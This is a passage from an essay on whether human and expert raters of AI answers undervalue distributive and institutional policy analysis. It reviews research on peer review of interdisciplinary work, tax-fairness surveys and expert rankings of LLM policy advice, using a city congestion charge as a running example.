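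Lawyers show similar strengths in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested language models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee and an LLM judge, GPT-4o, gave broadly similar marks for style and language, but the committee found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o largely missed, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the much better papers from the much worse ones. The study compares experts with a model that is now old, not with lay people, but it fits the earlier findings that neuroscience experts gave no extra credit for irrelevant neuroscience and that mathematically trained graduates gave none for a nonsense equation.

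Experts miss errors too. Only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the references were accurate. After Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them a list of 34 questions about possible errors, the number who found invented details in references rose from one to eight. The experts also disagreed about what made an answer good. Some wanted full technical detail, while others found the same amount wordy. Some valued an admission of uncertainty, while others found it frustrating when they expected a definite answer.

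All ten worked in science or engineering, and their habits suit the content of their papers. An engineer would probably ask where the $20 million for the city charge came from. But the claim that the council can block the plan has no table or equation behind it, and checking it requires reading a statute or asking someone who has worked with the council. A rater who mainly checks numbers might leave that claim untested. Authors judging answers about their own papers are also a best case, because a hired expert will rarely know the material as well.

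### How much can experts put into words?

Some of what experts value may be tacit, meaning that they act on it but can't fully state it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They used real choices, such as which papers won prizes and which public comments US regulators answered. One model was given only each text's scores on a list of written criteria. Another was also given the text itself and learned directly from the choices.

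The researchers measured each model's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a chosen text above a rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that criteria capture is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the two values were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of about 57%. By field, the share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although some individual tasks fell lower. It was between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. Experts' selections from a large pool were the easiest to put into words, and popular votes were the hardest.

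This is encouraging for policy questions, because the legal tasks included comments on proposed regulations. But software found the criteria by searching for whatever predicted the experts' choices, and experts may do worse when they describe their own standards. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model to imitate each of their nine experts. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. For one expert, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

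The two results are compatible if people follow rules that they describe badly. Lin and colleagues also point out that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may be rationalisations. The method of adjusting the model could also be part of the reason. The model predicted scores for technical validity much better (36.4% correct on average) than scores for whether anyone needed the product (6.1%). Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to judgements that depend on values or outside knowledge. Judgements about distributive and institutional questions often depend on both.

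More detailed instructions may not make experts agree. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but additional rules did not. A developer could arrange similar discussions among raters, but if all the raters were economists, they might also strengthen whatever habits economists share.

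### Economists, lawyers and sociologists

No published study appears to compare how economists, lawyers and sociologists rate the same AI answer. The nearest test is in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), where most of the raters were doctoral students. The raters' field of study didn't significantly predict their scores, and neither did their year of study, familiarity with language models or English proficiency. This is some evidence against a large effect of field. However, the raters were scoring how well a model handled academic texts, which doesn't require choosing between disciplines' accounts of the same problem.

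The evidence that experts favour their own field is indirect. Experts in *SurveyLens* tended to prefer rubrics tailored to their own discipline, and the trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did, as shared training would produce. Neither result shows that experts mark down a sound answer because it came from another field.

Such a rating would be hard to interpret even if someone observed it. An economist who gives a low mark to an institutional answer about the city charge may dislike an unfamiliar style of argument, or may have noticed that the answer doesn't include the size of any effect. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give economists both a strong and a weak institutional answer. Economists who are merely strict should still rate the strong one well above the weak one, while economists who can't judge the framing would tend to rate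 both low.

### When does hiring experts help?

Experts are most useful when both answers come from their own field and one is worse by that field's standards. Suppose two cost-benefit answers differ on the city charge because one counts the money drivers pay as a loss to society but leaves out that the city receives it. An economist should catch the mistake, while a lay rater may well choose whichever answer is easier to read. Similarly, a lawyer is the right person to judge two answers that differ on whether state law lets the city keep the revenue.

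Economists are used to terms like "net benefit" and lawyers to terms like "enabling legislation", so when a cost-benefit answer competes with an institutional one, hiring economists may only change which framing is familiar. Either group would probably notice an unnecessary equation or an empty reference to fairness more reliably than lay raters do, which would improve the ratings in that respect. But when both answers are sound, the choice between them could still depend on whom the developer hired.

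Whether experts make better raters also depends on the raters' role. Expertise is a clear advantage when raters are there to provide evidence about facts their field studies. But if raters are meant to represent the public, replacing them with experts changes whose preferences count, so the panel could be less legitimate even though it is better informed.

A developer can't tell from agreement among the experts which of these situations applies. Ten economists might agree because one answer contains an error they can all see, or because they all learned to look for the same things.

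## How do reviewers treat work that crosses disciplines?

Research funders and journals asked specialists to choose between disciplines long before AI developers did. Their reviewers often judge work that combines several fields, including some that nobody on the panel knows well. Most studies of these decisions compare interdisciplinary work with single-discipline work, so they can't show whether reviewers prefer, say, economics to sociology. For the city charge, the nearest equivalent is a choice between an answer that covers costs, distribution and institutions and one that gives only the cost-benefit total.

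### Grant proposals in Australia

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received from 2010 to 2014. The programme covers basic research in every field from the arts to the sciences and funds 15% to 20% of proposals.

Each applicant picked one or more of 1,238 field codes and gave each a percentage. The codes form a tree, like a family tree of species. For example, one code for the study of evolutionary relationships belongs to evolutionary biology, which belongs to the biological sciences. Bromham and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure that ecologists use to compare the diversity of species in different places. A proposal with a single field scores 0, and one split evenly between very distant fields scores close to 1. A project shared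 by biologists and artists scores higher than one shared by biochemists and geneticists.

The chance of funding fell as this distance, *D*, rose:

$$P(\text{funded}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.355+0.403D}}$$

The formula gives a 20.5% chance at a distance of 0 and 14.7% at a distance of 1, so the most mixed proposals had a chance more than a quarter lower. Few real choices are that extreme. Moving a quarter of the way along the scale lowers the chance by about 1.6 percentage points.

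The drop remained after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the year, the number of codes, the main field, the number of lead researchers and the type of university. They also found that the more mixed proposals did worse in nearly every field. If mixed proposals simply averaged the success rates of their fields, mixing would have helped applicants from fields that rarely win grants. Applicants chose their own codes, which could have distorted the measure, but proposals with words such as "interdisciplinary" in the title or summary also had lower success rates.

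The analysis did not measure the quality of the proposals. It was the first large test of its kind, and earlier, smaller tests had given less clear results. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, noted that interviews and case studies gave a strong impression of a disadvantage for interdisciplinary work, but quantitative studies had not confirmed it. For example, a review of Britain's 1996 research assessment found no evidence of systematic discrimination.

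### Titles and references

A piece of work can cross disciplines in the question it asks or in the evidence it uses. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, measured the two separately for 128,950 papers that researchers submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing between 2018 and 2022. Topic interdisciplinarity is the mix of fields in a paper's title and abstract. Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity is the mix of fields in the works it cites. Software sorted each text into 19 broad fields, and Xiang and colleagues calculated both scores with the same formula:

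$$I = 1 - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here *p* is the share of each field and *s* is the similarity between two fields, which is 1 for a field paired with itself. If a paper is half physics and half biology, and the similarity between them is 0.2, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the paper scores 0.4. An even split between two closer fields, with a similarity of 0.8, would score only 0.1.

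A paper's chance of acceptance was 1.2 percentage points lower when its topic was one standard deviation more mixed, and 0.9 points higher when its references were. Individual reviewers showed the same pattern, with the chance of a positive recommendation 0.4 points lower for mixed topics and 0.7 points higher for mixed references.

Those figures look at each kind of mixing without holding the other constant, which hides part of both effects. Papers with mixed topics also tend to have mixed references (the correlation is 0.56), so the penalty and the benefit partly cancel. When Xiang and colleagues put both in one model, each effect roughly doubled. The coefficients imply approximately these changes in the chance of acceptance, compared with a paper that is average on both measures:

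| Topic | References | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More mixed | Average | -2 |
| Average | More mixed | +2 |
| More mixed | More mixed | +1 |
| More mixed | Less mixed | -5 |

("More" and "less" mean one standard deviation above or below average.)

Papers with highly mixed topics do no worse than the average paper when their references are highly mixed too, and Xiang and colleagues write that such papers are not penalised. But they still do about a point worse than papers with equally mixed references and a narrower topic. By the same coefficients, the penalty for a mixed topic disappears only when the references are about 2.3 standard deviations more mixed than average, which is true of few papers.

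Matching references might help because a broad question needs broad evidence. A paper on how air pollution affects health will be weak if it cites only physics, and reviewers would be right to mark it down. Editors may also send papers on broad questions to reviewers from several fields, who each expect to see their own field cited. Xiang and colleagues suggest both explanations. They also point out that references are easy to add, so an author can use them to show respect for a field without using much of its work. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, although only the first makes the penalty a judgement of quality.

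The penalty also depended on the journal. The publisher lists 28 of the 62 journals as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, and in those journals both kinds of mixing were associated with better results. Their reviewers may be better at recognising merits outside one field, or may look for them because they know the journal's scope. However, authors choose where to submit, and a paper that mixes physics with education may fail at a physics journal because the journal's readers have no use for it, which isn't quite the same as prejudice. In the 34 single-subject journals, mixed references were associated with better reviews but not with more acceptances, which is hard to reconcile with the advice from Xiang and colleagues to cite widely whatever the journal.

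A drop of 1.2 points per standard deviation adds up to between five and six points across the whole scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in Australia. The two scales aren't identical, though. The journals accepted about half of the papers in the sample, so the relative loss was much smaller than for grants. The true penalty may be larger. Xiang and colleagues could score only papers that appeared in a public index, and many rejected papers never do, so rejected papers were 60.5% of submissions but 45.1% of the sample. The journals also publish mostly physical science, where few papers reach as far as economics or sociology.

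### How do panels reach agreement?

*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) used 81 interviews about 12 panels that awarded American fellowships in the social sciences and humanities to study what reviewers were thinking, which acceptance rates don't reveal. The interviewees included 49 panel members, whom the researchers usually questioned within days of their panel's meeting.

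A second paper from the same interviews, *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009), sorts the panellists' arguments into four styles. A panellist could use more than one:

| Style | What the panellist values | All panellists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Detail and complexity, for intellectual reasons | 78% | 71% |
| Positivist | Testable hypotheses and general findings, for intellectual reasons | 29% | 57% |
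| Constructivist | Detail and complexity, with attention to the researcher's own position | 22% | 14% |
| Utilitarian | Testable hypotheses that bear on real-world problems | 10% | 19% |

These panels show no general preference for formal, quantified work. Even among the social scientists, more praised attention to detail than hypothesis testing. But only two of the 49 were economists, and a panel with more economists might have argued differently.

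The panellists said they avoided deadlock, despite their different standards, by judging each proposal by the standards of its own field, which Mallard and colleagues call cognitive contextualization. One anthropologist gave a political scientist's proposal high marks because it included a lot of fieldwork for a political scientist. She would have marked it lower if an anthropologist had written it. Panellists also deferred to whoever knew the subject best and considered it bad manners to attack another discipline's methods.

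This is encouraging for anyone who wants raters to judge an institutional answer as a lawyer or political scientist would. But the evidence is limited to panellists' accounts of their own fairness, and nobody checked whether the winning proposals were the best ones. Of the 49 panellists, 31 used only one style when they described their decisions. Some of what panellists called respect for other fields was staying quiet about them. A political scientist who struggled to see the point of detailed historical work said he tended to "shut up on the history ones". His restraint probably protected good history proposals from a bad judge, but he wasn't applying historians' standards.

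The arrangement failed three times. In one case, a geographer had written that she would "measure" a change. An economist took this to mean numbers and objected that the proposal had no method for producing them. He believed he was holding the applicant to her own standard. A historian thought she meant a qualitative assessment and accused him of imposing his discipline on hers. The panel had seven minutes to discuss the proposal, which wasn't enough to settle what the word meant. It funded the proposal, but the historian doubted that it would have done so "if I hadn't thrown a fit".

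In another case, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against three colleagues who thought it had strayed into their own fields and needed much more detail there. The panel had to vote, which was very unusual. In the third case, a political scientist called a proposal ideological, while others counted political commitment as a strength. Two more panellists read it during a break and disliked it, and its main supporter conceded. In all three cases, the panellists knew that they should apply the standards of the right field but disagreed about which field that was.

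Most panellists believed they were hardest on their own field because they could see its weaknesses. One panel chair said that adding specialists on the Middle East reduced the number of Middle East proposals that got through. Philosophers were an exception. Their field won few awards, and colleagues said they were eager to see it on the list. A historian admitted that being tough on history was a luxury, since history always did well.

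When panellists knew little about a subject, they relied more on personal taste. Lamont and colleagues, who changed some details to protect identities, describe an anthropologist who supported a proposal on songbirds just after a trip to watch them, and a former tennis player who supported one on sport. Panellists did not consider this unfair, because someone from outside the field had no career interest in the result.

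*Partial and particularistic* (Oxley, 2025) is less reassuring. Oxley observed grant panels at a wide variety of funders, interviewed panellists, and found that individual reviewers tended to favour work close to their own. Panel discussion could preserve or even strengthen this tendency. Both accounts may be right, since an economist can judge a weak economics proposal harshly and still assume that the important questions are economic. But where they conflict, Oxley's observations deserve extra weight, because people are bad at noticing their own favouritism. One panellist whom Lamont and colleagues interviewed suspected himself of favouritism, checked his scores, and told the panel he had been marking anthropology and history lower than the other social sciences.

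### Bias, weaker proposals or no competent reviewer?

Interdisciplinary proposals might fail to win funding because reviewers are biased against them, because they are worse, or because no reviewer is competent to judge every part of them. Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, accepts the Australian result as robust but says it could reflect either inadequate review or lower quality.

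The best evidence against a universal bias comes from COST, a European programme that funds international research networks. COST has no disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, and the programme finds reviewers with matching expertise. Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, reports that how interdisciplinary a COST proposal was made no difference to its score, whatever its disciplines or those of its reviewers. If all reviewers disliked mixed work, or if mixed work were always weaker, interdisciplinary proposals should face the same penalty at COST as in Australia. But networks exist to connect people, so mixing fields may be easier to justify in a network than in a single research project. Seeber leaves open whether the result would hold for grants to individuals or small teams.

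Interdisciplinary proposals may in fact be weaker. Working across fields takes time, and Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that the average quality may differ. Panellists told Lamont and colleagues that bad interdisciplinary proposals were "fast and loose", borrowing a theorist's vocabulary without really using the theory.

For published work, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2022), in *The interdisciplinarity dilemma*, compared papers by the same researcher, which removes differences in talent between researchers. Their data covered 23,926 articles by 6,105 people at the University of Florida:

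| Change in an article's references | Citations | Use across different fields |
|---|---|---|
| More disciplines | Higher | Higher |
| More even balance between disciplines | Lower | Higher |
| More distant disciplines | Lower | Lower |

The Australian measure rises with balance and distance, both of which were associated with fewer citations. Reviewers therefore marked down the kind of work that other researchers also cite less once it is published. This fits the view that reviewers were right, but citations are weak evidence here because they come from researchers who work in disciplines. A paper that falls between two fields may go uncited for the same reason that its proposal went unfunded. By contrast, Park, Maity and colleagues (2026) conclude that interdisciplinary papers supported by disciplinary grants have deep and broad impact, although papers that had already won funding are not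 a fair sample of proposals.

Finding a competent reviewer is another problem. In *Conclave in the Tower of Babel*, Laudel argues that a new combination of expertise has no peers in the usual sense, because nobody else works on it. Bammer describes a study she worked on about whether doctors should prescribe heroin to dependent users. The police worried that prescription would attract users from elsewhere. None of the disciplines in the project had considered this, and a reviewer from any of them might have thought it irrelevant. Estimating the number of heroin users was essential but might have seemed routine to a demographer. Only the economists did work that was new by their own field's standards. Specialists could therefore have marked down both the policy question and most of the research needed to answer it.

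Researchers who combine software engineering with other fields make similar complaints in *Not real or too soft?* (2025). They report that reviewers called their work out of scope or lacked the expertise to judge it, though rejected authors are not neutral. They advise each other to keep a narrow focus that makes the benefit to software engineering clear, and to choose a lead author from the field of the journal or conference.

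Work that crosses disciplines can be penalized even by competent, unbiased reviewers if several of them must approve it. Suppose a proposal needs two approvals and each reviewer approves 60% of what they read. If the reviewers always agree, 60% of proposals pass, but if their decisions are independent, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% do. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, though those from different fields are probably closer to independent. Teplitskiy mentions a similar reason for the penalty on mixed topics, the difficulty of pleasing multiple audiences, in *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025).

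Poor matching between reviewers and proposals explains the most findings. It accounts for the drop in Australia, the lack of a drop at COST and the better results at interdisciplinary journals, without assuming that reviewers dislike mixed work. Nobody has ruled out that proposals joining very distant fields are also somewhat weaker on average. A funder could test this by sending the same proposals both to disciplinary panels and to individually matched reviewers. If the mixed proposals did badly with both, weaker work would be the likelier cause.

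### From panels to raters

We can infer little about AI answers from the size of these penalties. A reviewer wary of an interdisciplinary proposal may doubt that the team can learn each other's methods in three years, a concern that doesn't apply to a finished answer of a few paragraphs. It is safer to compare how reviewers and raters of AI answers behave, and in that comparison the differences in their working conditions matter a great deal.

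Panellists know they will have to defend their scores to colleagues. Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, finds that this can make them read more systematically, to protect their reputations. Raters usually work alone and fast, and they don't have to explain to a sociologist why they preferred an answer framed by economics. They therefore have less reason to look past a first impression, but they also avoid the group pressure that can reinforce a panel's habits.

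Judging work by its own field's standards is also harder for raters than for panellists. A fellowship proposal is labelled with the applicant's discipline, but an AI answer about the city charge isn't labelled as an institutional analysis. A rater who doesn't recognise it as one may see only an answer with no estimate of the benefits. Panellists misread each other's standards over the word "measure" even though they knew the applicant's field and a historian was there to object.

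The political scientist who didn't understand history proposals left them to the historians, but a rater can't easily defer to someone else. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who doesn't understand the institutional answer must still choose between the two answers, or at best declare a tie, and the reward model is trained on that choice like any other.

Reviewers' reliance on personal taste probably carries over best to people rating AI answers, since they are outsiders to most of the subjects they judge. A rater who drives to work, for example, may favour whichever answer takes drivers' complaints seriously. Such tastes would partly cancel out across many raters, unless the developer recruits people with similar lives.

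Expert raters may not reliably favour answers from their own discipline. Panellists say they are hard on their own fields. If economists are equally hard on economics, an economist might see a flaw in a cost-benefit answer and choose a plausible institutional answer instead, having missed its flaws.

The journal results also suggest that an answer combining several framings could do badly if it is presented as covering economics, fairness and politics but cites sources only for the economics, like a paper with a broad title and narrow references. It might do better if it also cited sources on who pays the charge and who can block it. This is a guess from physics journals, but it would be easy to test with two versions of the same answer.

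## Do raters undervalue distributive and institutional analysis?

Raters might mark down an answer about who loses or who holds power because of how it reads, or because they don't care much about the content. The best evidence on how much people care about distribution comes from surveys about taxes, which suggest that ordinary Americans care a great deal. The evidence on institutions is thinner and less encouraging.

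### Three videos about taxes

Stantcheva's *Understanding Tax Policy* reports two surveys from 2019. One asked roughly 2,780 Americans about income tax, and the other asked 2,360 about the estate tax, which falls on what wealthy people leave when they die. The participants belonged to commercial panels and resemble paid raters in that they took surveys for rewards. Some, chosen at random, first watched one of three short videos in the style of an introductory economics class.

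The redistribution video on income tax gave the shares of national income that go to the top 1%, the top 10% and everyone else. It explained how progressive taxes, which take a larger share of higher incomes, reduce inequality, and suggested that a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The efficiency video explained how taxes can shrink the economy, for example when people turn down a second job or hide income. The "economist" video played both and ended with a scale that weighed lower inequality and higher revenue against the economic costs.

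Stantcheva compared each video's effect on support for these taxes with the gap in support between Democrats and Republicans:

| Video | Progressive income tax | Estate tax |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Up by 23% of the gap | Up by about 30% of the gap |
| Efficiency | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Economist (both) | Up by 18% of the gap | Up by about 30% of the gap |

People who watched the efficiency video were more likely to think that taxes on high incomes hurt the economy, but they supported those taxes about as much as before. The economist video is the closest to an AI answer that covers both sides, and its viewers' support for progressive taxes rose almost as much as that of people who had heard nothing about the costs.

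Some of the contrast may come from the design of the videos. The redistribution video opened with figures, while the efficiency video on income tax had no quantitative evidence and presented the costs as merely possible. If people give more weight to quantified claims, the redistribution video had an advantage unrelated to fairness. The efficiency video on the estate tax also listed possible economic benefits, so it gave viewers no clear reason to change their views in either direction.

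The measure of support may have favoured redistribution too. It included questions about whether progressive taxation is a good tool for reducing inequality and whether the government should reduce income differences. Those questions relate directly to a video about how taxes reduce inequality, but not to one about people turning down work. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that distributive information changes people's minds, but weaker evidence that efficiency doesn't matter to them.

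The rest of the survey supports the same reading without relying on the videos. Stantcheva estimated how much of the partisan gap on income tax each belief could account for. The belief that higher taxes hurt the economy accounted for 7%. Not seeing inequality as a serious problem and believing that high earners are entitled to keep their income each accounted for 21%. These are correlations, and she notes that people may adopt such beliefs because of their party.

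This is a reason to expect lay raters to welcome distributive content in AI answers rather than penalise it. That expectation fits Kyrychenko and colleagues' finding that people gave higher scores to replies that offered several points of view. But Stantcheva measured what people thought of taxes, not of the videos, and an answer can change a rater's mind about a policy without getting a higher score.

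People also disagree about which kind of fairness matters. In the estate tax survey, 32% thought it fair that children from wealthy families have better amenities, such as schools, but 53% thought it fair that they inherit more. When Stantcheva asked participants to choose, 58% sided with parents' right to pass on all their wealth over children's claim to a more equal start. Raters who care about fairness as much as the answer's author could therefore mark down a distributive answer that considers only one of these principles.

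### Do economists reason differently?

In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities. The economists' positions on policies followed their values more closely than their estimates of the economic effects, which is similar to what Stantcheva found among the public. The surveys therefore don't support a neat division between economists who judge policies by efficiency and everyone else, who judges them by fairness.

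Economists and the public still reach very different conclusions. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared the two groups' answers to the same policy questions and found an average difference of 35 percentage points. The gap was largest on the questions where economists agreed most, and telling people what the experts thought did little to change their answers. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that ordinary people doubted assumptions that economists took for granted.

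The city charge shows how that could happen. An economist who says the charge benefits the city may be assuming that the city will spend the revenue sensibly. A resident who disagrees may accept all the figures but expect the city to waste the money. That objection is institutional, even if the resident wouldn't call it that. An answer that explained who controls the revenue might therefore appeal more to lay raters than to economists.

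### The city charge with income weights

The idea that a dollar matters less to a rich person can also go directly into a cost-benefit calculation. The usual total counts every dollar equally, so the $45 million that richer residents gain outweighs the $25 million that poorer residents lose. An economist can instead multiply each group's gain or loss by a weight that depends on its income:

$$w = \left(\frac{y}{y_{\text{median}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

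Here *y* is the group's income and *y* with the subscript "median" is the national median. The elasticity, *ε*, sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. When *ε* is 1.4, an extra dollar is worth about 1.4% less to someone whose income is 1% higher.

Suppose that the residents who gain earn twice the median income and those who lose earn half of it. Their weights are about 0.38 and 2.64, and the total becomes

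$$0.38 \times 45 - 2.64 \times 25 \approx 17 - 66 = -49$$

The net gain of $20 million has become a net loss of about $49 million, measured in dollars to a person on the median income. The estimates of what each group gains or loses haven't changed. The result depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Weighted total |
|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | +$20 million |
| 0.42 | About zero |
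| 1 | -$27.5 million |
| 1.4 | -$49 million |

Anyone who accepts these incomes and an elasticity above about 0.42 should conclude that the charge does more harm than good as it stands. If the city shifted about $22 million of the benefit from richer residents to poorer ones, perhaps through better buses, the weighted loss would disappear. The ordinary total would be $20 million whether or not the charge paid for buses.

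The figure of 1.4 comes from the November 2023 version of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. That version allowed agencies to use these weights but did not require them to. In January 2025 the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still describes the 2023 version as rescinded.

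Supporters of weights worry that the ordinary total can leave out large losses to poor people. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research and advocacy group, gives the example of a 2019 proposal to restrict who could receive food aid. The official analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from the recipients to the government. Transfers cancel out in the total, as the city's charge does, so the largest effect on poor families didn't count as a cost. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could apply weights and that this would counter a bias against people with low incomes.

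Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, supports distributive analysis but opposes distributional weights. He reviewed the draft guidance for the government and called its advice that agencies report distributional effects "a very worthwhile advance". He thought the draft gave agencies too much choice over which groups to report on, and proposed standard income groups so that agencies' results could be compared. He also argued that neither economists nor policymakers agree on a set of weights. Knowing that an extra dollar may mean less to a person as they get richer doesn't settle how to compare one person's dollar with another's.

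Viscusi also points out that agencies already redistribute without weights, because they put the same value on preventing a death whatever the victim's income. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, the standard value is 1.9 times the value for a worker at the 10th percentile. The city would make a similar choice by valuing everyone's time at the same hourly rate, which would shrink its richer residents' $45 million gain. An unweighted total can therefore also include distributive judgements.

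Another objection to weights is that cash is often a cheaper way to help poor people. The residents who gain from the charge could compensate the others for their full $25 million loss and still be $20 million ahead, so rejecting the charge because of the weighted total would forgo that gain. This argument is sound if the city compensates those who lose, but neither total shows whether it will, which is an institutional question.

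An answer that gave the $45 million and the $25 million separately, before applying any weights, would test more fairly whether raters value distributional information than one that reported a loss of $49 million. Raters could give the second answer a low mark without undervaluing distribution. Viscusi, for example, might well object to it, yet he wants agencies to report gains and losses by income group.

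### Why do people drink orange juice at breakfast?

A different problem for institutional analysis is that raters may not think of institutions. In *The inherence heuristic*, Cimpian and Salomon (2014) argue that people tend to explain a pattern by the built-in features of the things involved. When asked why people drink orange juice at breakfast, people first think of facts about the juice, such as its sharp taste. They quickly form an explanation from these facts (a sharp taste wakes you up) and often stop there. They are less likely to consider how growers marketed the juice, because that history is harder to recall.

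In the case of the city charge, a rater with the same habit might find it more natural to explain a poor resident's long drive to work by the resident's love of cars or bad planning, and overlook that no bus runs at six in the morning.

People can reason about structures, though. *The Development of Structural Thinking About Social Categories* (Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo, 2018) tested whether children and adults could explain a difference between groups by the constraints on them rather than by their nature. Three- and four-year-olds showed signs of this kind of thinking, and five- and six-year-olds showed more, though still less than adults. So people probably prefer inherent features because they think of them first, not because they can't understand structural explanations.

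Cimpian and Salomon's argument is mainly about how people produce explanations, while raters judge explanations they are given. An institutional answer supplies the facts that the rater would have failed to recall. Raters may therefore appreciate an institutional explanation when they see one but not notice when an answer lacks it. No study appears to have tested this with AI answers.

Stantcheva's results also suggest that people care about institutions in a general way. Lower trust in government accounted for 23% of the partisan gap on income tax, more than any other belief she measured. Support for higher taxes depended on how the government would use the money. 76% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans would accept higher taxes to improve schools for children from low-income families, compared with 59% and 48% for infrastructure.

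But a rater who distrusts the city government might like an institutional answer about its council merely because it is unflattering. To find out whether raters value the analysis itself, a researcher would need to include an institutional answer that gives reasons to expect the council to do well.

### Individual and systemic remedies

Even researchers may overlook institutions. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) argue that behavioural scientists, themselves included, put too much effort into changing individual choices (the i-frame) and too little into changing the system in which people choose (the s-frame). For retirement savings, an i-frame policy might encourage workers to save more, while an s-frame policy would change the pension system.

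Chater and Loewenstein make two criticisms of i-frame policies, which try to change individual behavior. The effects of these policies have been disappointingly small, and focusing on individuals can draw support away from larger reforms, which suits companies that oppose regulation. The best evidence for the second criticism is *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019), which found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that made green electricity the default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

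That experiment suggests that an easy individual remedy can make a systemic one look unnecessary. If one AI answer to a question about traffic recommends sending commuters reminders about the bus and another recommends a charge that needs a new state law, the reminders may look like an easy fix. An estimate of how few people would switch to the bus could then help the institutional answer. However, the participants were choosing policies, and raters may reward an answer for its explanation even when they dislike its recommendation.

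Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to popularise nudges, replied to this kind of criticism in *The Rhetoric of Reaction Redux* (2023). He argues that people have long attacked modest reforms as futile or as a threat to something more important, and that such attacks are sometimes right but often wrong. A government can both encourage people to take the bus and charge them for driving. Whether the first policy weakens support for the second has to be tested in each case, and the carbon tax experiment shows that better information can prevent this loss of support.

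Both sides could be right about different things. Sunstein's reply makes a good case for using small policies alongside large ones, but it doesn't address which remedies researchers or raters think of in the first place. Chater and Loewenstein are criticising specialists in human judgement, their own field, which gives some reason to doubt that expertise alone corrects the habit.

### Experts rank advice on social security

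*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) directly compares AI and human policy advice. The researchers removed the recommendations from ten papers on Chinese social security and asked two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to write new ones from the rest of each paper. Three experts then ranked the AI and original recommendations without knowing which was which.

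DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine papers and the human authors on the remaining one. GPT-4o came last on nine. Both models are now old, but the reasons for the rankings are still informative. The experts praised DeepSeek-R1 for coordinating several government departments, designing new institutions and setting clear numerical targets. For instance, a paper on delivery riders recommended contributions that fit their incomes, while DeepSeek-R1 specified that riders who earned less than 60% of the local average wage could pay pension contributions on a reduced base of 40% to 50%.

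Experts in this field seem to have marked advice down for being vague, not for being about institutions. GPT-4o recommended promoting respect for elderly parents and raising awareness of disability, and the experts often described its advice as general or lacking in force. The human authors won on only one paper, where they proposed paid leave for people who care for disabled relatives and a system of payments to carers. These proposals were at least as institutional as anything GPT-4o wrote.

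The experts also thought that DeepSeek-R1's proposals would cost more and meet more resistance than the human ones, but still ranked DeepSeek-R1's first. They may have given more weight to detail than to feasibility. A plan for a new supervisory system deals with institutions, but it is poor institutional analysis if it leaves out who would block it. DeepSeek-R1's advice on delivery riders gave no support for its claim that social resistance would be low.

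The comparison has a serious weakness. The human authors had written in paragraphs, so Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense their advice into bullet points, which other experts then checked for meaning. The models' advice was already in bullet points. If condensing removed details from the human text, and the experts judging the advice favoured detail, DeepSeek-R1's lead is partly an artefact of the condensing. The results also don't show how much of the winning advice's appeal came from institutional design and how much from numerical targets, because it had both.

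Automated tests can give this kind of analysis less credit than these experts did. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *POLIS-Bench*, point out that existing tests of AI models neglect the competing values in policy analysis. But in their own test, an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference drawn from the official policy document and checks for information the reference doesn't cover. An answer could therefore fail for correctly identifying a group the government had overlooked.

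### When should the other answer win?

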